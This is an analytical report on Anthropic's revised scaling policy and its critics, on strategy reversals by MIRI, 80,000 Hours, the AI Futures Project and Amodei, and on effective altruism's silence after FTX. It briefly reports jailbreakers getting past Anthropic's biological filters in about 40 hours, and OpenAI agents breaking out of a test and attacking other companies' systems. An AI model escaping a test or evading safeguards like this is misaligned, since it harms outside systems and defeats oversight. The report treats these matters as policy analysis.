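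A company that paused in the grey zone would bear all the disadvantages and, Karnofsky argues, would persuade hardly anyone. Outsiders would think it was raising a false alarm, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He still thinks a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, but he can't define them well enough in advance to promise a pause.

The May 2025 decision also shows that a company can act sensibly when it does not know whether a risk is high. Anthropic took precautions, which it could do because the safeguards were ready. At the higher levels, the safeguards might be years away. The same uncertainty would then require a long pause, a far greater burden than using safeguards that already exist.

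A defender of the old policy can add that the promise was supposed to apply in the grey zone. Anthropic had accepted the burden of proof, so if it could not show that a model was safe enough, it was supposed to stop, whatever outsiders thought. Karnofsky's argument gives good reason to doubt that a pause would alarm governments, but no reason to think that continuing is safe. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think that the first Risk Report adequately supported the conclusion that the danger from automated research was very low.

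### What the critics had been told

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so he could not follow the Sirens' song. Habryka had been accusing Anthropic of breaking an earlier, informal promise not to push AI capabilities forward. Employees disputed this but told him that the RSP was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

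Habryka cited an online exchange with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Hubinger answered that he had only been correcting a claim that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, and that whether Anthropic might later change the policy was a separate question. Habryka thought this missed the point, because a company that can change its conditions at any time has not committed itself to them. He compared such a company to a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy a week later and shares them.

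Most of Habryka's evidence is his memory of private conversations, which can't show how many employees talked this way. But Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Habryka exempted Karnofsky from his complaint and said that Karnofsky's statements had been clear and consistent. They disagree about how much a company owes to people who believed an impression it created.

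Habryka thinks the false impression did practical harm. He had repeatedly warned that Anthropic could not protect its models from hostile states, but employees dismissed this and deferred to the company's head of security. He also recalled telling people who wanted the United States to beat China to advanced AI that China would steal the models. They replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. If many people reasoned this way, a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep distorted other people's strategies as well as its own. Another participant, who had discussed the same kind of security with funders and policy researchers, had never heard any of them mention the RSP.

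Habryka was also less impressed by the work on jailbreaks, and guessed that about ten hours of effort could defeat any model's safeguards. Other participants pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the protections did not cover at the time. A researcher involved in that demonstration said that his team later got past the biological filters too, in roughly 40 hours, and that Anthropic then fixed the flaw. Habryka acknowledged that he might be wrong. The exchange does little to weaken Karnofsky's claim that the policy improved the safeguards, but it does weaken any claim that they would stop a determined expert.

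Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a decision can be right and still break a promise. Karnofsky asks people to judge the revision on its merits, but someone could agree with him about every change and still trust Anthropic's next promise less, having learned that it will drop a commitment it becomes convinced is a mistake. A company that wants its promises believed has to answer for the broken one separately, for instance by admitting who relied on it and saying which current promises it might also drop.

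Other critics disagreed that the policy should have been easier to change. They expect a company under commercial pressure to find good arguments for an exception, so they want its commitments to be as rigid as possible. They see the year Karnofsky spent getting the policy changed as a sign that the commitment worked as intended. If the prospect of a pause distorts a company's judgment of its own models, as Karnofsky's evidence of pressure on threshold decisions suggests, someone outside the company could make that judgment instead. Anthropic has invited more outside review, but it still decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold.

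Karnofsky answers that nobody yet understands the risks well enough to write rigid rules that will stay good. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and the people in a company who care most about safety may spend their time on compliance. This is a serious objection to detailed technical requirements, but it is less persuasive against a simple duty to stop and explain, which would not have required anyone to predict the right safeguards.

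Williams and Freund, who work at the research organization GovAI but wrote in a personal capacity, changed their minds as they studied the new version. They were rather negative at first, mainly because of the change to the pause commitment. They feared that Anthropic would cause much less alarm by admitting to an unacceptable danger in a Risk Report than by breaking a promise to pause, and that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding any transparency.

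But Williams and Freund had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they concluded that it had only three options. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They thought the last was best, because the escape clause would have encouraged the company to play down how much its models added to the danger. They also welcomed the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, but they wanted more from Anthropic, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals. They noted that the company would mostly be evaluating itself. They said that whether the revision did more good than harm would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted.

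### Crossing the new threshold

The remaining threshold for AI research got its first real test within nine months. In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. For example, if models normally become 9 times more powerful in a year, measured by computing power and efficiency combined, doubling the speed would bring two years' progress in one and make them 9 × 9 = 81 times more powerful. Anthropic does not count cases where AI tools only make up for a slowdown from other causes.

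In August the company reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen an unredacted version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought it had (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Other readers could not check, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*,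 2026).

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. According to Zinner, the company made no separate announcement on its website and did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

The declaration fits Karnofsky's prediction that it would be easier to be honest about risk once the answer no longer triggered a pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to insist that 1.97 fell short of 2. But the company was also about to sell shares to the public, and it could have faced legal trouble for leaving an important fact out of its filing. A similar declaration in an ordinary Risk Report would be better evidence for his view.

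Critics can point out that Anthropic announced it had reached roughly the higher of the old policy's two thresholds less than nine months after dropping the commitment that would have applied there. Karnofsky believed that this threshold would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down. Version 3.0 set a threshold close to it, but the definition has changed twice since then, so the comparison is rough. At this level, Anthropic is now publicly committed to security research, close monitoring of its own AI development and outside reviews, but not to a pause.

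On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

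Anthropic's share price rose by about 7 percent when the market opened. This is some evidence against the idea that investors punish any company that slows down alone, although the delay lasted only six weeks and Karnofsky had feared one lasting years. The delay did not win back the company's critics. That month, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and over 100 people had protested outside its offices. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, so their anger is weak evidence of how much breaking the pause commitment hurt Anthropic.

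### Learning or competition

Anthropic presented version 3.0 as the result of what it had learned over more than two years. Karnofsky likewise said the revision was mainly about correcting design flaws. But in the policy itself, Anthropic gives competition as the reason for the change. It writes that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

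The two explanations are compatible, since a company can learn how much competitive pressure it is willing to resist. But they predict different things. If the old policy was badly designed, a better one could still include promises that require large sacrifices, whereas if competition was the real cause of the revision, Anthropic will drop any promise that requires a large enough sacrifice.

Much of the record looks like learning. Karnofsky's criticisms are specific, and several concern proposals he made himself, so he was not simply defending his earlier choices. Anthropic added duties as well as removing them, and it relied on forecasts to declare the new threshold crossed when it could have waited for firmer data.

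However, Anthropic dropped its most demanding commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October stock market filing to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, and that it will not slow down alone. The six-week delay weakens the second point only slightly. Amodei has proposed that the industry wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but the wait Anthropic is trying on its own is only 14 days.

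Anthropic has also kept rewriting thresholds as its models approached them. Its threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but since May 2026 it has covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for rare human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company says its models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new definition. Anthropic said the new wording better reflects the threat it is concerned about. If the threat of a pause had been the only pressure on these decisions, though, that pressure should have eased after February. The changelog describes no case in which Anthropic redefined a threshold so that one of its existing models would cross it. One such case would be good evidence that the company revises its policy in whichever direction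 the facts support.

OpenAI's revision of its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, also suggests that competition mattered. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic had broadened its own escape clause in much the same way six months earlier. OpenAI may have copied the idea, but competitive pressure could also have led both companies to it independently.

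Internal records from 2025 would help distinguish between the explanations. They could show whether staff considered keeping some form of pause commitment, and whether they rejected it because it would not reduce risk or because Anthropic would lose too much by pausing. An even better test would come if Anthropic had a clear lead over its competitors. It has promised to delay in that case until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and it could not blame its rivals if it went ahead anyway.

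Anthropic's lobbying is easier for outsiders to observe. A company that would fall behind if it alone were careful should want laws that make everyone careful. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to promote such laws than its own argument required. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development, but still rejected a general pause. If Congress takes up a bill like this, Anthropic will have to decide whether to support it even where it would slow the company down.

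## Strategy reversals by AI safety organizations and how they were received

Anthropic may have learned something or simply given way to its competitors, and the same doubt arises about any organization that changes its strategy. A change is an update if new evidence caused it, and drift if the organization would have moved anyway because of new staff, a new funder or the opinions of people around it. Outsiders can't observe the cause directly, but they can ask four questions.

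### Telling an update from drift

- Did the organization state its reason? Other people can then check whether the reason is true and whether it supports the change.
- Did it name the old view as wrong? It may have made a mistake, or the world may have changed. But an organization that always blames the world never finds fault with its own judgment.
- Did the evidence come before the change? If it came afterwards, people may have collected it to defend a decision they had already made.
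- Did the change cost anything? A change that brings in money or approval would have been attractive without any evidence.

An organization can do well on all four questions and still choose a bad strategy. It can also make a good change without sacrificing anything, so the answer to the last question is only a clue.

Four cases are documented well enough to test this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moved from technical research to public communication and policy in 2023. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, narrowed its focus to advanced AI in 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has revised its predictions in both directions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei began calling for slower AI development in 2026.

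| Who changed | Reason stated | Old view named as wrong | Evidence came first | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Yes | Yes, for its main research programme | Yes | Less technical research, open dissent |
| 80,000 Hours | Yes | Its forecasts, but not its strategy | Yes, mostly forecasts | Some referrals and part of its audience |
| AI Futures Project | Usually | Yes, with numbers | Usually | Misleading headlines |
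| Amodei | Yes | No | Yes | A delay of at least six weeks |

### MIRI turns from research to policy

MIRI was founded in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. One of the founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI began working on how to make such AI safe. In 2017 it started a new, engineering-heavy research programme. By December 2020 Nate Soares had written that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

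MIRI then moved towards policy, for reasons it explained in its strategy update (MIRI, 2024). It had lost more of its hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and GPT-4 was more capable than some of its staff had expected. The public and politicians also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in TIME was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking participants how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, described this aim more bluntly as persuading the major powers to "shut down" frontier development worldwide.

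The evidence that MIRI's research had failed is fairly strong, because the people who had led it concluded this against their own interest. The evidence for the new strategy, policy work, was weaker, since a popular article shows that people will listen but not that governments will sign a treaty. MIRI itself thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, and chose it because every other plan it knew of looked worse. About three years passed between the admission of failure and the new priority, and MIRI spent some of that time looking for better research plans.

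MIRI also published an objection from one of its own staff in a footnote. The dissenter thought that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and that regulators and AI companies needed technical arguments more than public appeals. Publishing the objection made it harder for MIRI's staff to assume that everyone agreed.

Many readers on the Effective Altruism Forum praised MIRI's change of strategy, and one admired the "impressive epistemic humility" behind it. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would mainly discourage people from doing technical research. A supporter wondered whether staff recruited for research could do political work.

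Measures of trust are poor. One commenter sarcastically accused MIRI of misrepresenting its earlier strategy, then apologised for the tone. More readers had agreed with the comment than disagreed, which the commenter took to mean that almost as many people distrusted MIRI as trusted it. Votes on one comment can't establish that, and a useful measure would need to survey the same kind of people before and after the change in strategy.

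At the end of 2024, MIRI had about two years of reserves and was uncertain about its funding after that. Without explanations from donors, we cannot tell whether the change of strategy was related to that uncertainty.

### 80,000 Hours narrows its advice

MIRI called its change a "major shift in focus" in its newsletter. 80,000 Hours (2025) described its change as not that big "at the most zoomed out level", though it upset many more of its readers. The charity had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. From 2025, it would focus its new work on helping people make the arrival of AGI (AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board) go well, and keep its older material on other problems online.

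80,000 Hours explained that AGI by 2030 had become plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It cited forecasts, research on the limits to AI growth and the opinions of people at AI companies. The forum announcement used the phrase "by 2030", but *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), on the charity's own website, used "within the next decade". The difference matters for checking the premise later, because a world without AGI in 2032 would count against the forum wording but not the website wording.

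80,000 Hours did not call its earlier strategy a mistake, but the replies to readers showed a mismatch between what its staff believed and what its website conveyed. A student group organiser at the University of Chicago had already felt uncomfortable sending newcomers to the charity for general career advice, knowing how much it favoured AI. Another reader compared such referrals to a bait and switch. A third thought the new policy was an improvement because a charity with strong views should be open about them. In Argyris's terms, 80,000 Hours had brought its espoused theory closer to its theory-in-use.

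The Chicago organiser expected to stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours. Another critic cited a survey of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. About 30 percent of respondents said they would not have joined if the movement had not focused on their top cause. 80,000 Hours accepted that its audience might shrink. It did not estimate in the announcement how much it might shrink, or how many people it hoped to move into AI work in exchange.

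Several readers asked the organization to protect its reputation by putting the AI work under a separate name. Staff had thought about a second website but were leaning against it, partly because it would take time and partly because they wanted their main site to reflect what they considered most important. So they chose to give up some of one audience's trust in order to tell everyone what they believed.

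Much of the criticism concerned how the change was announced. One reader summarized the announcement's tone as "AI risk is really bad and urgent let's go all in". The head of the charity's web programme, who had reviewed the text, wished it had shown more of the thought behind the trade-offs. *80,000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, written by a newcomer, called the change potentially justified but expressed wariness because the charity had not asked for input. A senior employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the student groups, disagreed with some details but not with the principle of changing course on new information.

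80,000 Hours said it would look for signs that the strategy was failing, but would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing it. A forum user, untanglerfish, wanted a firmer commitment, such as a promise to return to the broader focus if AI investment or test results fell short of a stated figure by 2030. In reply to a similar worry, staff member Koehler said it is hard to stay open to changing one's mind while pursuing a goal with enough focus to be effective. The rapid AI progress of 2026 supports the charity's premise about timing, but it can't show whether narrower advice led people to more useful jobs.

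### Whether METR reversed at all

Some critics say that scaling policies, which METR helped invent, failed as a route to government policy. They say evaluators then went back to using their tests to inform politicians and the public. Others reply that METR was testing models before anyone proposed scaling policies, so the testing was never just a way to bring about such policies.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists three lines of work for that autumn: assessing the risk of losing control of AI across the industry, measuring capabilities, and testing how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour. Outsiders may disagree about whether this list shows that METR gave anything up, because an organization can change its emphasis one project at a time. Internal records of why METR chose each project, and what it turned down, would be better evidence.

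METR does at least have influence in its current role. In September 2026, Amodei named it as an example of the outside evaluators that Anthropic would give employee-like access. Two months later, METR's findings about Anthropic led a group of forecasters to make their largest revision of the year.

### Forecasts that moved both ways

Those forecasters were the AI Futures Project, which in April 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes vastly superhuman within about a year. The group's changes of mind are easier to follow than anyone else's because it publishes dated numbers. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the forecast history of two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The figures are medians, the dates by which each thought there was an even chance that AI would match top experts at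 virtually all mental tasks. The last row applies a later change of about a year and a half.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Most of the changes have a stated cause. For example, Lifland's median forecast went from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because the group had corrected its forecasting model. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

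AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes that April's shorter timelines mainly to faster progress in AI coding. The evidence included new measurements of how long a task AI systems could complete, as well as personal impressions. Kokotajlo had assumed that AI would need to handle tasks that take a person three years before it could replace programmers, and he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That may have been a good judgment, but other people can't check it as they could check a test score.

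Lifland also admitted that he had forgotten exactly why his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but he thought one reason was that he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Their opinions were evidence only to the extent that they knew something he did not.

A long run of revisions in one direction is a rough sign of this kind of drift, because people who have taken in all the evidence they have should not be able to predict which way their next revision will go. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen about one time in 16, though a median need not be exactly as likely to rise as to fall. He may have been reacting too slowly to news of rapid progress, but a run of real surprises would produce the same pattern.

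When the AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts, it got headlines such as the Guardian's "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The group complained that reporters had compared the most likely year in its old forecast with a different kind of figure from the new one. The most likely year can come well before the median if the forecaster thinks a long delay is possible. The forecasts had lengthened by less than readers of those articles would have thought, and the group had never been confident about 2027. Lasting harm to its reputation is hard to see. According to the group, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that September.

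*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, reported slightly shorter forecasts and somewhat more confidence in them. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by then below 4 percent. All of them now expected that in 2027 AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this an even chance of happening before 2029.

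A large change in a forecast can be the right response to a large surprise. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent probability to a theory of fast progress and 80 percent to a theory of slower progress. Then a result comes in that was 40 percent likely under the fast theory and 4 percent likely under the slower one. The result multiplies the odds of the fast theory by ten, from 1:4 to 10:4, which raises its probability from 20 to 71 percent.

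The jump is only as reliable as the measurement, though. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the revision, reports that METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were. If the figure were 1.1, there would be little to explain. Lifland and colleagues said openly that their model had been wrong, but could not reach a firm conclusion about why. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records several other people who shortened their forecasts in response to METR's report, and many sceptics.

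The group's earlier move to longer timelines is better evidence of its honesty than its November revision. The earlier change weakened the scenario that had made the group famous, whereas the November revision returned to 2027, as the group noted in the title with the words "After All".

### Amodei asks for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) justified his September call for a slowdown on the grounds that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked other companies' systems. He had also come under pressure from his own staff, many of whom had signed the employees' letter on pacing in July. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that an Anthropic employee had quit over safety days before. The timing therefore fits both new evidence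 and pressure from inside the company.

Amodei wrote that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023, and did not say that he had been wrong to oppose one earlier. He argued that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later models, and compared studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. This may be true, but it does not answer people who wanted a short pause in 2023 mainly to make later pauses easier to arrange.

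His claim that circumstances had changed would be more convincing if he had said in advance what circumstances would justify slowing down. Anthropic's first scaling policy did set such conditions, but less than seven months before the essay, the company dropped its commitment to pause.

Amodei reversed his position on speed but kept Anthropic's underlying strategy. In his second essay, in November, he wrote that the company's theory of change, which is to build AI carefully and push rivals to match its standards, "remains the same." He conceded that Anthropic had surely made many mistakes, though he named none in that passage, and he thought its record supported the overall strategy. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable.

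Several observers reacted coolly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported favourable responses from the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that bound everyone would help preserve Anthropic's lead, so the proposal required less sacrifice from Anthropic than it would have from a company that was behind. Amodei's voluntary steps are better evidence of sacrifice, but they were small, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that the company's shares rose on the news.

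Politicians who opposed regulation were unmoved. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium and told companies to make their own products safe. David Sacks, who had shaped the Trump administration's hands-off policy, told Amodei to "go ahead" without waiting for permission. In December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) still described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

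People who wanted more caution were disappointed too. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the second essay a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) mocked the company's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve its successors. Over the six model generations in his argument, the waits would total only 84 days.

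### What the audiences reacted to

Levy and colleagues found that people forgave a president who dropped a threat because of new information. The four reversals loosely fit this finding, since all came with reasons and even many critics accepted the right to change course. But no experimenter vouched for the evidence in MIRI's or Amodei's statements, and readers often disagreed about it.

The cases fit less well with Dorison and colleagues' finding that people place more trust in an executive who sticks with a failing product. MIRI's forum readers praised it for abandoning a failed programme, but they value changing one's mind much more than most people do. Praising MIRI in a comment also cost them nothing, whereas participants in the experiment handed over real money.

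Neither experiment tested an admission of error. The president pointed to new information, and the executive simply stopped. The results therefore apply better to someone like Amodei, who said the world had changed, than to MIRI, which said its programme had failed.

People's reactions to these reversals mostly matched their opinion of the new policy. Readers who wanted a halt to AI development liked MIRI's change, while a reader who wanted more technical research did not. People who worked on other causes were among those most worried about 80,000 Hours' change. Amodei took a position between two camps and was criticized by both. This fits Snyder and Borghard's finding that the public's response to threats of war depended mostly on the policy itself.

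### Reversals that nobody announced

All these organizations judged that they could safely change strategy in public. Suppose ten groups privately conclude that their strategies are failing. Four expect their supporters to accept a change, announce one and keep most of their funding. The other six expect to lose their main funder and say nothing. An observer would see only the four well-received reversals and might conclude that the other six had nothing to fear, though they may have been right about their funders.

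The four cases are also unusually well documented by the people involved. MIRI and 80,000 Hours had established reputations and staff who could spend days answering critics, and Amodei runs one of the leading AI companies. A small campaign group with a single donor has less protection. If it reverses and then closes, it may leave little more than an inactive website, and outsiders cannot study a reversal that never happens.

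Confidential interviews with former staff could recover some of the missing cases, especially if researchers asked what people had stopped believing before they left. Funders could count how many grantees asked to change their plans and track what happened to their next grants. Organizations could also follow the AI Futures Project's example and publish their confidence in their own strategies every few months. A group whose estimate fell from 60 to 30 percent would then have to explain why it was keeping the same strategy.

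## What effective altruism changed after the FTX collapse

Organizations sometimes stay quiet about a failure because their lawyers tell them to. For more than a year after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, legal advice kept leaders of effective altruism from explaining their part in its rise, while many members were asking what had gone wrong.

Effective altruism grew out of efforts to find the charities that do the most good per dollar. Many of its members came to believe that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best uses of money, and its donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety. By 2022 the movement relied mainly on two funders, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Sam Bankman-Fried, who had founded FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research and said he would give away about 99 percent of his wealth.

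### Ties to Bankman-Fried

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, had introduced Bankman-Fried to it. Bankman-Fried later sat on the board of the US arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (jenn, 2025) estimated that his FTX Future Fund awarded roughly $150 million to $200 million in grants. Nick Beckstead ran the foundation behind the fund, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to it. Both men were also trustees of Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed about a dozen projects, including 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

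The movement therefore had a lot to defend when FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. MacAskill had publicly praised Bankman-Fried's generosity and modest car. Some Effective Ventures projects had already spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. And people who prided themselves on careful reasoning had trusted a man who was stealing from his customers. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

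The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund might not honour its grants, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX's 'Effective Altruism' Future Fund Team Resigns*. In *A personal statement on FTX*, from the same month, MacAskill expressed rage at those responsible and shame that he might have lent them goodwill that "laundered fraud". He called on the community to reflect on how the deception had happened.

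### Why the people who knew most said least

Effective Ventures then required its staff and trustees to get central approval for anything they said publicly about FTX. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, by its American chief executive (Robinson, 2024), explains that the lawyers handling FTX's bankruptcy had to recover as much money as possible for creditors and could use a careless or mistaken statement against the charity. Even working out how much FTX money the charity held took time.

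The charity's structure made this worse. One person's candid blog post could have led to legal costs for every project in the charity, including those whose staff had no interest in discussing FTX. Managers also hesitated to explain the risks to their staff, because sharing a lawyer's advice too widely can end legal privilege, the rule that keeps such advice out of court. Privilege works differently in Britain and the United States, and the charity operated in both.

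MacAskill had a post about FTX ready by March 2023. By then Effective Ventures had hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX, and Mintz worried that his account would influence other witnesses. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024), he recalls the firm saying it might resign if he published. Effective Ventures generally followed Mintz's view but could not share its legal advice with him, so he found it hard to weigh the pros and cons of publishing. He gave his account in April 2024, about 17 months after the collapse.

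Both men say they underestimated how long the legal process would take. Short delays can add up to a long one without anyone deciding whether the total is worth it, because each delay seems acceptable when the alternative is a lawsuit. If lawyers ask for another six weeks of silence 12 times in a row, the total is almost 17 months.

Effective Ventures relaxed the rules in February 2023, but some staff stayed quiet because they were confused or scared. Two board members had planned to explain the policy publicly, but both resigned before doing so. Robinson took over their drafts, then put them aside for more urgent work. He thinks the policy badly damaged the community's understanding of the crisis and its trust in leaders. He and his colleagues were fairly confident at the time that it was too strict, because when they pressed their outside lawyers for reasons, they often found the advice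 too broad. He is still unsure whether adopting the policy was a mistake, since it may have prevented undeserved lawsuits.

The legal danger to charities funded by FTX was real. According to *FTX examiner report*, a forum post about the bankruptcy, FTX companies had made over 1,200 charitable donations, and the estate recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. In December, Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* that Effective Ventures had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The charity's silence therefore did not reduce its repayment of the 2022 money, though it may have discouraged further claims.

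Some members thought silence would also protect the movement's reputation. One, who had spent 20 years in a multinational company, replied to MacAskill that any admission that effective altruists should have done better would sound like a confession, and that the movement should present itself as another of Bankman-Fried's victims. Another reader answered that outsiders would not believe this just because the movement repeated it. That reader also pointed out that companies following the usual crisis playbook go quiet but quickly remove everyone close to the scandal, whether or not they are guilty. Effective altruism had gone quiet but had not made these removals. They would have been unfair to some people, but without them the movement had a greater need for an investigation that outsiders could trust.

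### What investigators asked, and what they left out

Mintz interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. The charity published this conclusion in December 2023 but withheld the details, saying that they could expose confidences and waive legal privilege. The next day the lead investigator, Halperin (2023), confirmed the summary. He added that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, who had pleaded guilty, had testified at the trial that only they and Bankman-Fried knew. Effective Ventures chose and paid Mintz, but the three witnesses had no obvious reason to protect the charity.

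The UK's Charity Commission examined whether the British trustees had protected the charity's assets and managed their conflicts of interest. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that they had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse, but it found problems before then. Because Beckstead and MacAskill held positions with both the charity and its donor, it was not always clear which they were acting for. New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX failed, and the charity had not consistently followed its own financial policies as its income grew. However, the regulator found no evidence that either trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

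Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed a report that "found no wrongdoing", but a reader of *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* (Gledhill, 2024) had a "slightly less rosy picture". Effective altruism began partly as a criticism of ineffective charities, and the reader was frustrated to learn that one of its central organizations had lacked basic controls.

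Neither inquiry covered whether leaders had ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried, the question that most troubled many members. Members of a volunteer project on reform wanted a comprehensive investigation of the movement's links to FTX, but knew of nobody carrying one out. Wise (2023), in *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, reports that the project took about two months of one person's time, mostly her own. She interviewed around 20 people in six countries, and the project produced advice on boards, whistleblowing and conflicts of interest. Few of the reforms it considered looked like clear improvements, because thoughtful people often disagreed about whether they would help or do harm.

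In the comments, a member of the project suggested that no organization saw an investigation as its job. Open Philanthropy had been something of a competitor to the Future Fund, and the Centre for Effective Altruism had taken FTX money. Open Philanthropy would also probably have had to pay for an investigation, which might have discouraged investigators from publishing its mistakes.

Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board of Effective Ventures over what she considered serious mistakes before and after the crisis. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (2024), an anonymous post, repeated her call for outsiders to investigate and publish their findings.

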